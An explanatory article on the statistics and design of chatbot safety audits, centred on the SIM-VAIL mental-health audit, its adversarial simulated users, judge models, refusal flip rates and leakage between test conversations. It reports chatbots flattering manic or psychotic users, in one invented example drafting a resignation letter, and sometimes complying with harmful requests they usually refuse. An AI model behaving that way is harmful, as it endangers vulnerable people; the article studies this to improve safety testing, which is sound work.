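# Repeated independent conversations in chatbot safety audits: variance, isolation and statistical power

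## How an audit with repeated conversations is built

A chatbot safety audit is a planned series of test conversations. The auditors choose which kinds of user to play, talk to the chatbot being tested (the target chatbot) as those users, and score its replies. For instance, they may check whether it gives dangerous medical advice or encourages a person in crisis to do something rash.

Chatbots do not answer the same way every time, because they choose each word partly at random. An auditor who holds one conversation and sees the chatbot encourage a dangerous plan learns that this can happen, but not whether it happens in nearly every conversation or in one out of fifty. The auditor therefore does not know the failure rate, which is the probability that a new conversation in the same situation ends in behaviour the audit counts as unsafe.

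Running each situation several times from the beginning lets an auditor tell occasional failures from habitual ones, which testing more situations once each cannot do. Suppose an audit runs 270 situations once each, and the chatbot's true failure rate in every situation is one in fifty. On average, about five conversations will be unsafe by chance. The auditor cannot tell those five transcripts from the transcripts of a chatbot that fails habitually in the same five situations.

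*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, August 2026) describes an audit of this kind, called SIM-VAIL, which comprises 810 conversations. The researchers were concerned that ordinary supportive behaviour, such as agreeing with people and reassuring them, can reinforce a mental illness in vulnerable users. Exposing real patients to that risk would be unethical, and human testers are slow and hard to standardise, so a language model, the simulated user, played the patient. Another language model, the judge, scored the conversations.

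### Profiles, cells and replicates

A profile is the written description of the person whom the simulated user plays. SIM-VAIL's profiles combine a vulnerability with an intent. There are five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and insecure attachment, meaning a strong fear of abandonment. The six intents describe what the user wants from the chatbot:

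- agreement with a distorted belief
- approval for a risky action
- reassurance that makes it easier to avoid something
- an exclusive emotional bond
- agreement that nothing is wrong
- admiration for an extreme mental state

Five times six gives 30 profiles.

Three psychiatrists on the team developed the descriptions, which Weilnhammer and colleagues print in full. The profile for mania and risky action, for example, describes someone in a manic state who is excited about a sudden career change or a large financial bet and treats it as obviously right. A general instruction before every profile requires the simulated user to speak naturally, never state its goal, and never ask for explicit methods of self-harm, violence or crime. Weilnhammer and colleagues included the last rule so that an unsafe reply would reflect how the chatbot handles a vulnerable person, not how it handles an openly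 forbidden request.

The team then paired each profile with each of nine target chatbots, making 270 combinations, called cells. In each cell, they ran three complete conversations, called replicates, each from the start. The total is 5 × 6 × 9 × 3 = 810 conversations, or 90 per chatbot.

### One conversation from start to finish

The team ran the audit with Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from Anthropic, as the simulated user. At the start of a replicate, the simulated user received its profile and was instructed to stay in role while steering the target chatbot towards an unsafe reply. It wrote an opening message, and each of its later messages responded to what the chatbot had just written. One message and the chatbot's reply made up a turn.

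Each conversation ended after ten turns, or sooner if the simulated user determined that the chatbot had already failed in a clinically relevant way. The median was eight turns, and replicates of the same cell could differ in length. One of the journal's reviewers objected that early stopping might hide chatbots that recover later. In response, Weilnhammer and colleagues continued 766 conversations to the tenth turn. They report that the mean score for concerning behaviour rose by 0.23 points on a ten-point scale, so the chatbots did not recover on average.

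The conversations also had to be isolated from one another. The team made separate calls for each replicate to the target chatbot's API, the interface through which programs send messages to a model. No conversation had access to the transcript, scores or state of any other. In a reply to reviewers, published in the journal's *Peer Review File*, the team added that the chatbots had no account memory or stored history of the user.

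After each conversation, the judge (Claude Opus 4.5) read the whole transcript and gave it a whole-number score from 1 to 10 on each of 39 dimensions, 13 of them about mental health. The broadest dimension is "concerning behavior", where 1 means none and 10 means clearly harmful.

Weilnhammer and colleagues checked the automated judge in two ways. First, they had a model from a different company, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, rescore all 810 conversations, and its scores correlated with the originals at 0.91. They also asked 27 doctors to rate single exchanges, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored separately. The doctors' ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.49, while ratings by two doctors of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. By that measure, the automated scores are about as good as one doctor's opinion. The low correlation between doctors also calls for caution, because it suggests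 that clinicians disagree a good deal about what counts as unsafe.

### One cell, three conversations

The example below pairs an unnamed chatbot with the manic user who wants backing for a risky decision. The three conversations and their scores are invented.

In the first conversation, the user has slept three hours in two days and plans to resign tomorrow to start a company. The chatbot asks about the lack of sleep and suggests waiting a week before making a final decision. The judge gives it a 2. In the second, the user plans to put all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The chatbot is a little too enthusiastic at first but soon recommends talking to somebody, and the judge gives it a 3. The third conversation begins much like the first, but this time the chatbot matches the user's excitement, praises the boldness of the idea, and is drafting the resignation letter by the sixth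 turn. The judge gives it an 8.

An auditor who had held only one of these conversations would have reported a 2, a 3 or an 8. The average, about 4.3, does not describe any of the three conversations. With all three, the auditor can conclude that this chatbot can fail this user but does not always do so. One conversation could have shown only one of those facts.

An auditor must decide which scores count as failures before calculating a failure rate. SIM-VAIL measures degrees of risk and sets no general pass mark, although Weilnhammer and colleagues used a score of 7 or more on a single reply to choose the starting points for a follow-up experiment. With that threshold, the invented cell has one failure in three conversations. Three conversations are too few to put the failure rate at one third, because a chatbot that fails in a tenth of such conversations would produce exactly one failure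 in three about 24% of the time, and one that fails in two thirds of them would do so about 22% of the time.

The rate is also specific to the cell, which includes the adversarial simulated user. In its summary of the study, the University of Oxford warns against reading the results as estimates of how often concerning exchanges occur in ordinary use.

### Fresh sampling

Weilnhammer and colleagues describe the replicates in each cell as "three independent conversations with fresh sampling". Fresh sampling means that the simulated user and the chatbot both generate every message anew in each replicate, while the instructions, models and settings stay fixed. In the invented cell, the simulated user follows the same profile each time but writes a new opening message, which is why one conversation involves a company and another a restaurant.

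Some cheaper procedures also give an auditor three numbers, and it is easy to mistake them for replicates.

One way to repeat a question is to ask it again in the same chat, but the first answer is then part of the text the chatbot is responding to. A chatbot that has just drafted a resignation letter may well respond in a similar way when asked again. SIM-VAIL's scores for concerning behaviour rose, on the whole, as conversations went on, so an early answer and a late one can differ for reasons other than chance. Repeating a question within a chat therefore tests how the chatbot behaves deep into one conversation, not how it would begin a new one.

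Rescoring a transcript repeats only the judgement. If the judge scores the third invented conversation again and gives it a 7, the auditor learns something about the judge. The comparison with GPT-5.2 was this kind of test. It makes a single high score more believable, but it cannot show whether the chatbot would earn that score again in a new conversation.

An auditor might also rerun the conversation with a fixed seed, the number that starts a computer's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of random draws, so if the method works as intended, the rerun reproduces the first conversation word for word. This is useful for checking software, but the identical transcripts provide no more evidence about the chatbot than a single transcript does.

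SIM-VAIL also includes a procedure that branches existing conversations instead of sampling new ones. In 482 conversations, it went back to the first reply that scored 7 or more, rewrote a single message near that point, and compared the continuation with one that followed the original message. Replacing the chatbot's unsafe reply with a safer one also lowered the scores of its later replies, and the difference was still detectable five turns later. Both branches need the same history so that the difference can be attributed to the rewritten message. That shared history also means neither branch is a new replicate of the cell, because each continues a conversation that had already gone wrong.

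### What the audit found

Scores for concerning behaviour varied widely across the nine chatbots, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest and xAI's Grok 4 highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. Among simulated users with a mental-health vulnerability, the chatbots showed the most concerning behaviour towards those with psychosis and mania and the least towards those with OCD. The user's intent also mattered. Chatbots showed more concerning behaviour towards users with OCD when those users sought dependence on the chatbot or help with a risky plan. They showed much less towards simulated users without a mental-health vulnerability.

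Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 on a scale that starts at 1, so almost all of its 90 conversations got the lowest possible score. The same model also played the user in those conversations. To check for favouritism, Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated its audit with OpenAI's GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge. The average rose to 1.9, still below the 3.02 that GPT-5, the next-best chatbot, had scored in the main audit. Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the shared model family does not explain the result. Favouritism is unlikely to explain the whole gap, but the two scores come from different judges, and the team did not repeat the audit for the other eight chatbots.

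The audit's scores do not describe current products, so they are not a guide to which chatbot to use today. According to the model list from Weilnhammer and colleagues, the oldest of the nine models, GPT-4o, dates from May 2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The scores may not have described the consumer apps even at the time, because the audit reached the models through an API, without the system prompts, safety filters and memory that a company may add to its app.

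### Why three replicates

The only reason the article gives for repeating each cell is that chatbot responses are nondeterministic. This supports holding more than one conversation per cell but does not explain the choice of three. The main text, methods and *Peer Review File* contain no calculation of how many replicates the audit needed to detect a difference of a given size. The three reviewers asked about the ten-turn limit, the reliability of the judge and the statistical treatment of whole-number scores, but not about the number of repeats.

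There are practical arguments for using three conversations per cell, though the paper does not give them. If a cell has only two conversations, with scores of 2 and 8, an auditor can see that they disagree but cannot tell which is unusual. Three is the smallest number at which one result can stand out from the rest. A fourth conversation in every cell would have added 270 conversations, or roughly 2,100 turns to generate and score.

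## Why the same test gives different results on different runs

All three replicates of a cell start from the same profile, instructions and settings. They diverge while the models are running, usually beginning with the random choice of a single word.

### How a chatbot picks its next word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random, so a token with a probability of 60% comes up about 60 times in 100 draws. It then adds the token to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

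Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the draw favours the likeliest tokens. If token *i* has the score *zᵢ*, its probability at temperature *T* is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ* / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ* / *T*)

where the sum runs over all tokens. A low temperature widens the gaps between the scores, so the likeliest token wins more often. To convert probabilities at temperature 1 to another temperature by hand, raise each one to the power 1/*T* and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

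Suppose the manic user in the invented cell has just announced a plan to resign tomorrow, and the chatbot's reply can begin with one of only three words. The probabilities at temperature 1 are invented, and those at 0.5 follow from the formula.

| First word of the reply | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| "Before" (as in "Before you decide") | 60% | 78% |
| "That" | 30% | 20% |
| "Congratulations" | 10% | 2% |

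At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the right-hand column. The chance that at least one of three replicates opens with "Congratulations" falls from 27% to 6%. An auditor who lowers the temperature therefore sees less of the chatbot's unusual behaviour, even if ordinary users encounter it at temperature 1.

In SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer and colleagues generally kept the default temperature of 1. The default settings also turn off two common filters that exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. With these settings, unlikely tokens add up over a long conversation. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being an odd choice, a 3,000-token conversation will contain about three odd choices on average.

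### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same reply

At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score instead of drawing one at random. Engineers call this greedy decoding. The same prompt should then produce the same reply every time, but in practice it often does not.

Results differ between runs because of rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1230 + 4 + 4 comes to 1230 if the computer adds from left to right, because 1234 rounds back to 1230 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240.

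*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues against the common explanation that results differ mainly because the many processors on a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order and so add their results in a different order each time. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result.

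According to He, servers process requests from many users in batches, and the software splits up the sums differently depending on the batch size. The last digits of a model's scores therefore depend on how busy the server is. As *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a difference in the last digit can change which token scores highest when the top two scores are very close.

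Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Those 8 replies account for at most 8 of the 80 versions, so the other 992 must have diverged later. When the lab switched to routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical, which is strong evidence for He's explanation.

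How often replies diverge depends on the set-up. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one prompt on a small model, first alone and then in four different batches. Only the batch of eight identical prompts changed the reply, starting at token 58. The number format can make a large difference. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model solved maths problems on several hardware and batch configurations. Over 90% of its outputs diverged at some point with a common 16-bit format, compared with 2.2% with a 32-bit format.

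Auditors who run an open model on their own machines can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running open models, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This mode also accepts a seed for each request, which makes replies repeatable above temperature zero. Auditors who use a commercial chatbot through an API, as SIM-VAIL's did, do not control the batches, and the provider may also update the model or route requests to different servers.

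Even if a temperature of zero made results perfectly repeatable, it could still change a model's average behaviour. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI coding agents ten times on each of 500 software problems, for 60,000 runs in all. In one set-up, a model called DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at temperature 1 and 20.4% at temperature zero. Its success rate varied equally between runs at both temperatures, with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. For another model, the standard deviation rose from 0.7 points at its usual temperature to 1.2 at zero. These were coding tasks, but the same concern applies to safety audits. If users talk to a chatbot at temperature 1, its failure rate in those conversations may differ from the rate an auditor measures at temperature zero.

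### How small differences grow over a conversation

Each chatbot reply influences the rest of the conversation. In the invented cell, suppose two replicates begin with the same message about resigning. In one, the chatbot's first word is "Before", and it asks how the user has been sleeping. The user mentions three hours in two days, so the chatbot now has a sign of mania to consider in its later replies. In the other, the first word is "Congratulations". The user responds with a business plan, and sleep never comes up. By the third turn, the two conversations are quite different, although the chatbot's settings and the user's profile are the same in both.

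The simulated user probably widens the gap between runs, because its adversarial instructions encourage it to build on any enthusiasm the chatbot shows. It can also end the conversation early, so a chance difference can change the conversation's length as well as its content.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) gave chatbots tasks such as coding and arithmetic, with the instructions either all in one message or in pieces over a conversation. In the conversations, a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. They ran each task ten times and scored each result from 0 to 100. They measured unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores for the same task. Across 15 models, unreliability rose by an average of 112% when the instructions came in pieces.

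In a smaller experiment, they set the temperatures of the chatbot and the simulated user separately. The figures below show unreliability in points.

| Set-up | GPT-4o at temperature 1 | GPT-4o at 0 | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All instructions in one message | 17.8 | 2.8 | 16.0 | 6.8 |
| Conversation, user at temperature 1 | 41.0 | 31.8 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, user at temperature 0 | 35.8 | 29.7 | 38.5 | 30.5 |

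For single messages, temperature zero removed most of the variation. In conversations, a gap of about 30 points remained even with both models at temperature zero. Laban and Hayashi attribute this to small early differences that compound over later turns. Their simulated user only chose and rephrased pieces of a fixed instruction, while SIM-VAIL's invents its own story, which gives conversations more room to diverge. Laban and Hayashi also used older models and measured task success, so their figures do not carry over directly to safety scores.

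In SIM-VAIL's branching experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues substituted safer replies, which lowered the chatbot's later scores by about 0.4 points on average. The gap did not shrink significantly over the following turns. This is a modest effect for a deliberate rewrite of a whole message. A chance difference of one word would usually have a smaller effect, but a conversation contains thousands of words where such a difference can occur.

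Making every run exactly repeatable would not make the outcome robust to small changes in wording. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (2026) studied groups of language models that deliberate together and found that rewording with the same meaning sent their discussions in different directions, even when exact reruns gave identical results. Real users phrase the same worry in many ways, so an auditor who removes all randomness from a test sees only one of the conversations that might have happened.

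### Separating the chatbot, the simulated user and the judge

Each new replicate regenerates the chatbot's replies, the simulated user's messages and the judge's score. The scores of 2, 3 and 8 in the invented cell could differ because the chatbot behaved differently, the user pushed harder in one conversation, or the judge was harsher. An auditor can find out which by holding some of these fixed and regenerating the rest.

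| Procedure | What the auditor regenerates | What makes the scores differ |
|---|---|---|
| Score one transcript several times | The score | Judge |
| Regenerate one reply after a fixed history | One reply and its score | Chatbot and judge |
| Replay the same user messages from the start | All the chatbot's replies and the score | Chatbot and judge |
| Run a new replicate | Everything | Chatbot, simulated user and judge |

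Rescoring is the cheapest procedure, and the results vary widely between judges. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), several language models judged the same material three times. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot answers, the most consistent judge reached the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between scores for the same answer made up 44.7% of the total variance.

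SIM-VAIL's judge was much steadier. Weilnhammer and colleagues scored every conversation with the original scoring guide and again with two paraphrases of it. They report an intraclass correlation of 0.96 for concerning behaviour, which means that 96% of the variance in scores lay between different transcripts and only about 4% came from rescoring. For replicates of the same cell, the correlation was 0.75, which leaves 25% of the variance between replicates. Most of the difference between replicates therefore came from the conversations, not the judge. The contrast with the 44.7% is probably due partly to SIM-VAIL's transcripts, which range from harmless to clearly harmful. A given amount of judge noise makes up a smaller share of the variance when the transcripts differ more.

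Lowering a judge's temperature is an easy way to remove some of the noise in its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of automated essay marking, found that between 38% and 100% of the variation in repeated scores, depending on the judge, came from running the judge at a temperature of 0.7 instead of zero. But lowering the temperature barely changed how harsh each judge was on average. Averaging many scores from a judge that is too lenient also reduces the noise without correcting the leniency. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which also has judges score each response three times, reports a judge's agreement with itself separately from its agreement with people.

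An auditor can estimate how much of the variation comes from the chatbot by taking the user's messages from one transcript and sending them in the same order several times, letting the chatbot write new replies each time. This works well for the opening turn, but later messages may not fit the new replies. If the chatbot asked about sleep in the original conversation but not in the replay, the user's second message still answers that question. The chatbot may then respond to the oddness of the message instead of the user's state of mind.

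Regenerating a single reply after a fixed history avoids this problem, because everything before the reply still makes sense. It shows how much the chatbot's replies vary at that point, but not how the conversation would have developed. An auditor can also regenerate the simulated user's next message several times and compare the chatbot's responses.

In another part of the branching experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues regenerated each high-scoring reply twice, once after the original user message and once after a calmer version of it. The calmer message led to much less concerning replies. The team also needed new replies to the original message because it had selected these moments for their high scores, and a reply with an unusually high score tends to score lower on a second draw whatever the user writes. Comparing the replies to the calmer message with the original high-scoring replies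 would have overstated the benefit of the calmer message.

These procedures cannot divide the variation into separate shares for the chatbot and the user, because each reacts to the other. In the experiment by Laban and Hayashi, setting only the simulated user's temperature to zero lowered GPT-4o-mini's unreliability by 11.3 points, while setting only the chatbot's to zero raised it by 1.2. Setting both to zero lowered it by 19.3 points, almost twice the sum of the separate changes. Some of that difference may be due to chance, but the effects need not add up when one model's output is the other's input.

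### Larsen's study of changing refusals

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on repeated safety tests. Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The requests came from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 replies. Each test was a single request and reply, with no simulated user.

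A judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Larsen counts a request as flipping if its 20 labels are not all the same. The flip rate was 18.4% for Gemma, 26.3% for Qwen 2.5, 27.3% for Llama and 27.7% for Qwen 3.

The flip rates at each temperature, where only the seed varied, were as follows.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
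|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% |

The average flip rate rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Most of the rise for Gemma and Qwen 3 came between 0 and 0.3, so a slightly lower temperature would not have made those two models much steadier. Flip rates also depend on the number of replies, because each extra reply is another chance for the label to change. This is one reason the rates are higher for all 20 replies than for five.

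Many flips are changes between refusal and partial help, so not every flip is serious. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average flip rate across the four models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. This means that, on average, a model fully complied on some runs but not on others for about one request in nine. When partial help counted as compliance, the flip rate was 17.8%.

The flips were concentrated in certain subjects. In a closer analysis of Llama, 89.3% of the 112 requests about copyrighted material had at least five labels out of 20 that differed from the most common one. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. This is only partly reassuring for a mental-health audit, because the sample is small and the requests were blunt ones of the kind that SIM-VAIL's simulated users must not make. In an exploratory analysis, Larsen also found somewhat less stability for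 requests of more than one sentence.

Some flips came from the judge. At temperature zero, Llama gave identical replies with all five seeds for 643 requests, and the judge labelled one of those sets inconsistently. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical replies for only 154 requests, and the judge was inconsistent on nine of them. The judge alone therefore caused at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero. The true number is probably higher, since this check covers only requests with five identical replies. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed.

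The flip rate also depended on the judge. A second judge, Llama 3.1 70B, labelled the replies of two of the models and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. With its labels, Llama's flip rate was 32% instead of 27.3%. When Larsen kept only replies on which both judges agreed, the average flip rate for those two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop does not measure judge noise, because removing disputed replies also removes genuinely borderline behaviour.

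### Whether three samples are enough

Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, based on a test of how often the majority label in a small sample matches that of the full set. The test used only replies from Llama 3.1 8B, as labelled by Llama 3.1 70B. In the first column below, the full set is all 20 replies at mixed temperatures. In the other columns, it is the five replies at one temperature.

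| Samples | All temperatures | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 95.1% | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 96.3% | – | – | – | – |
| 10 | 97.8% | – | – | – | – |

These percentages look high partly because most requests are easy. According to the same judge, 68% of the requests got the same label all 20 times, so one sample is enough to get the majority label for those. All the errors come from the remaining 32%, where one sample misses the majority label about 23% of the time (7.5 divided by 32) and three samples miss it about 15% of the time. Going from one sample to three removes only about a third of the errors.

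A more basic problem for safety work is that the majority label hides occasional failures. Suppose a model refuses a request 18 times out of 20 and fully answers it twice. The majority label is refusal, and most of a random three of the 20 replies will also be refusals 98% of the time. But 72% of the time, those three replies will include neither failure. Larsen's test would count such a sample as a success, even though an auditor looking for harmful replies would have missed both. The number of repeats needed to find rare failures has to be calculated separately.

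The comparison is also somewhat circular, because the small samples come from the same replies that determine the majority. This matters most at a fixed temperature, where the full set has only five replies. If three of the five share a label, a sample of those three must agree with the majority. Five replies are also too few to show what the model usually does on a borderline request, and another five seeds might well produce a different majority. The figures for 20 replies are more reliable but mix four temperatures, while an audit normally uses one. At temperature 1, SIM-VAIL's setting, three samples reached 94.8% agreement with the majority even by this generous measure.

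It is unclear how far the results apply to the chatbots most people use. All four models are small, and the sample-size figures come from only one of them. Larsen notes that larger and commercial models may be more stable or less stable. The test also used only single replies of at most 512 tokens. Chance differences have more time to grow in a ten-turn conversation, so three such conversations may well be a less reliable guide to a chatbot's usual behaviour than three single replies were in this test.

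## Keeping conversations isolated from one another

Three replicates can show how much a chatbot varies only if each one starts with no information from the others. SIM-VAIL isolated its conversations largely through separate API calls. An auditor who tests a consumer app has more routes to block, because information can pass between conversations through the chat itself, the user's account and the browser. It can also pass through the auditor's own software, which runs the simulated user and the judge and saves the results.

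### Leaks through the website or app

A replicate started in the previous replicate's chat only continues the old conversation. The auditor needs to open a new chat for every replicate and check that it is new. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 800 people to put questions to ChatGPT or Gemini through their own accounts, with a new chat for each question. Four of the 32 ChatGPT conversations they inspected contained earlier messages. A script can make the same mistake if a page fails to load, so it helps to save each chat's address with its transcript.

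Starting a new chat does not isolate a conversation if the account carries information over. Many consumer chatbots store facts about the user, and some also draw on past chats. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that these products usually add the stored facts to the hidden instructions at the start of each new chat. If a user mentioned a manic episode last week, that fact may already be in the hidden instructions when they open a new chat today.

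The safest approach is to use a new account for each conversation and switch off memory and past-chat recall before the first message. Deleting memories between replicates is less reliable. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) told five consumer chatbots invented personal details, deleted the chats and stored memories, waited 48 hours and then asked about the details. On average across their tests, ChatGPT revealed the detail in 17.8% of replies, Replika in 15.4%, Copilot in 10.4%, Gemini in 3.7% and Claude in 2.1%. They chose rare values to make lucky guesses unlikely, although some details, such as whether someone drinks, have few possible answers.

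An empty memory page does not prove that the account retains nothing from earlier conversations either. Before the full deletion, asking directly about individual details recovered an average of 21 percentage points more of them than the chatbots' memory pages showed. Jarin and colleagues used the chatbots' websites because the companies' APIs lack long-term memory. An auditor who uses an API therefore avoids this problem, unless the test program adds its own memory.

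Browsers also keep cookies and other files that let a website recognise a returning visitor, sometimes even without a login. To measure the effect on Google search results, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results Pages*, fetched each page of results simultaneously in an ordinary window and in an incognito window that did not use the person's cookies. In a chatbot audit, using a new browser profile for each replicate likewise excludes existing cookies. Websites can also infer a visitor's location from the network connection, so all replicates should use connections in the same place.

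### Leaks through the auditor's own software

A simulated user has to adapt to the chatbot within a conversation, but it must not carry lessons into the next one. In the third conversation of the invented mania cell, the chatbot eventually drafted a resignation letter and scored an 8. If the simulated user received that transcript before a fourth conversation, it could ask for the letter in its opening message. The fourth score would then measure how the chatbot responds to a tactic that has already worked, and the auditor could no longer use it to estimate the original failure rate.

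Deliberate learning of this kind is a good way to find failures, and Pulipaka and colleagues used it to build their test cases. Their search program wrote scenarios, tried each on three models, and kept revising those that produced the worst replies. Failure rates on these cases are weak evidence of how often ordinary conversations go wrong. An auditor who wants a failure rate should use pilot conversations to settle the simulated user's instructions, leave those conversations out of the results, and start every counted conversation with a new simulated user that receives only its profile and the general instructions.

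The judge can also receive too much information. If it scores three transcripts in one prompt, a mediocre reply may look good beside a terrible one, or the judge may repeat its previous score. It is better to send each transcript in a separate call, without earlier scores or a label showing which chatbot or condition it came from.

Pulipaka and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in one control experiment. They had models answer questions without the stored memories, but still gave the judge those memories along with each reply. They note that the judge may have marked some replies as agreeing with the user's stored beliefs even though the model had never received those beliefs.

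Finally, test programs often cache replies to avoid sending the same request twice. With the cache on, a new replicate may receive replies saved from an earlier one. The simulated user gets the same instructions in every replicate, so the cache returns the same opening message. The request to the chatbot is then also the same, so the cache returns the same answer, and this continues until the last turn. With three replicates, the auditor gets three copies of one conversation and wrongly reports that the chatbot is perfectly consistent.

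Auditors can prevent this by switching the cache off or including the replicate number in the label under which the program stores each reply. The error is also easy to detect afterwards, because two long conversations at temperature 1 almost never match word for word. An auditor who finds identical transcripts should therefore suspect a cache. The prompt caching that API providers offer does not cause this problem, because it reuses only the computation for a repeated prompt and the model still generates a new reply.

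### Two kinds of damage

Leakage between replicates of the same cell usually makes them look too similar. Leakage between conditions, such as two profiles or two chatbots, biases the comparison between them. The invented scores below show both effects for the mania cell.

| Set-up | First score | Second score | Third score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations isolated | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4.3 |
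| Three mania conversations in a row on one account | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Three accounts, each with a depression conversation before the mania one | 5 | 7 | 9 | 7.0 |

In the second row, the user mentions in the first conversation that they have slept three hours in two days. The chatbot gives careful advice and stores the fact. The next two conversations begin with the lack of sleep in the chatbot's instructions, so it is cautious from the start. The auditor never sees the conversation that would have scored an 8 and concludes that the chatbot is reliably safe with this user.

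The leak could equally have caused more failures. If the first conversation had been the bad one, the chatbot might have stored that the user was leaving their job to start a company, and then encouraged the plan in the other two conversations. If a chatbot fails in a third of isolated conversations, three isolated replicates will include at least one failure 70% of the time. If the second and third replicates always repeat the result of the first, that falls to 33%, and the chance that all three fail rises from 4% to 33%. With strong leakage, the chatbot looks either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, depending on the result of the first conversation.

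Leakage between conversations can increase the spread of scores as well as reduce it. If the simulated user learns from each attempt, the scores may climb from 2 to 5 to 8, which looks like ordinary variation unless the auditor checks the scores in run order.

The third row of the table shows leakage between conditions. A simulated user with depression has told the chatbot about months of hopelessness and exhaustion. When a simulated user with mania then appears on the same account, full of energy and ready to resign, the chatbot treats the change as a recovery and congratulates them. The earlier conversations could instead have made the chatbot more careful, because a sudden high after a long low can be a sign of bipolar disorder. In either case, the auditor reports the scores as the chatbot's response to mania alone, even though the conversations about depression influenced them.

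This error is harder to spot because each of the three mania conversations has its own account, so they are isolated from one another and their scores vary as much as one would expect. More replicates would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. Randomising the order of the profiles helps a little, because the mania conversation then comes second only half the time, but it does not remove the bias, since depression after mania may affect the chatbot quite differently from mania after depression.

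### Lessons from web search

Researchers who audit search engines met this problem more than a decade ago. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, an extended version of a 2013 conference paper, call it the carry-over effect. When they searched Google from Boston for "hawaii" and then for "urban outfitters", a clothing chain, the results of the second search included the chain's shops in Hawaii as well as Boston.

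To find out how long one search affected the next, the team opened two browsers. They searched for "test" in the first, waited, and then searched for "touring" in both. When the wait was less than ten minutes, the two browsers shared about seven of their ten results for "touring", and the first browser's results included pages about Turing tests. After ten minutes the effect disappeared, and other pairs of words gave similar results. The team therefore waited 11 minutes between searches. Hoang and colleagues (2015) used the same interval in *Domain-specific queries and Web search personalization* and also had all their accounts search at the same time.

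Copying the 11-minute wait gains a chatbot auditor very little, because waiting works only when the carry-over fades. Google's carry-over seems to have come from a feature that used the previous search to interpret the next, and it applied only within a short session. But companies design chatbot memory to last for months, and the deletion experiment found traces after two days.

A second technique of Hannák and colleagues is more useful. In each experiment, they ran a duplicate of one account, with the same settings and the same searches at the same time. Any difference between the duplicates had to be noise, so the team treated only larger differences as personalisation. They compared 200 real Google users with new accounts in this way. A real user's results differed from a new account's 11.7 percentage points more often than two new accounts' results differed from each other. For 100 Bing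 users, the figure was 15.8 points. In tests with artificial accounts, only logging in and the location of the connection measurably affected the results.

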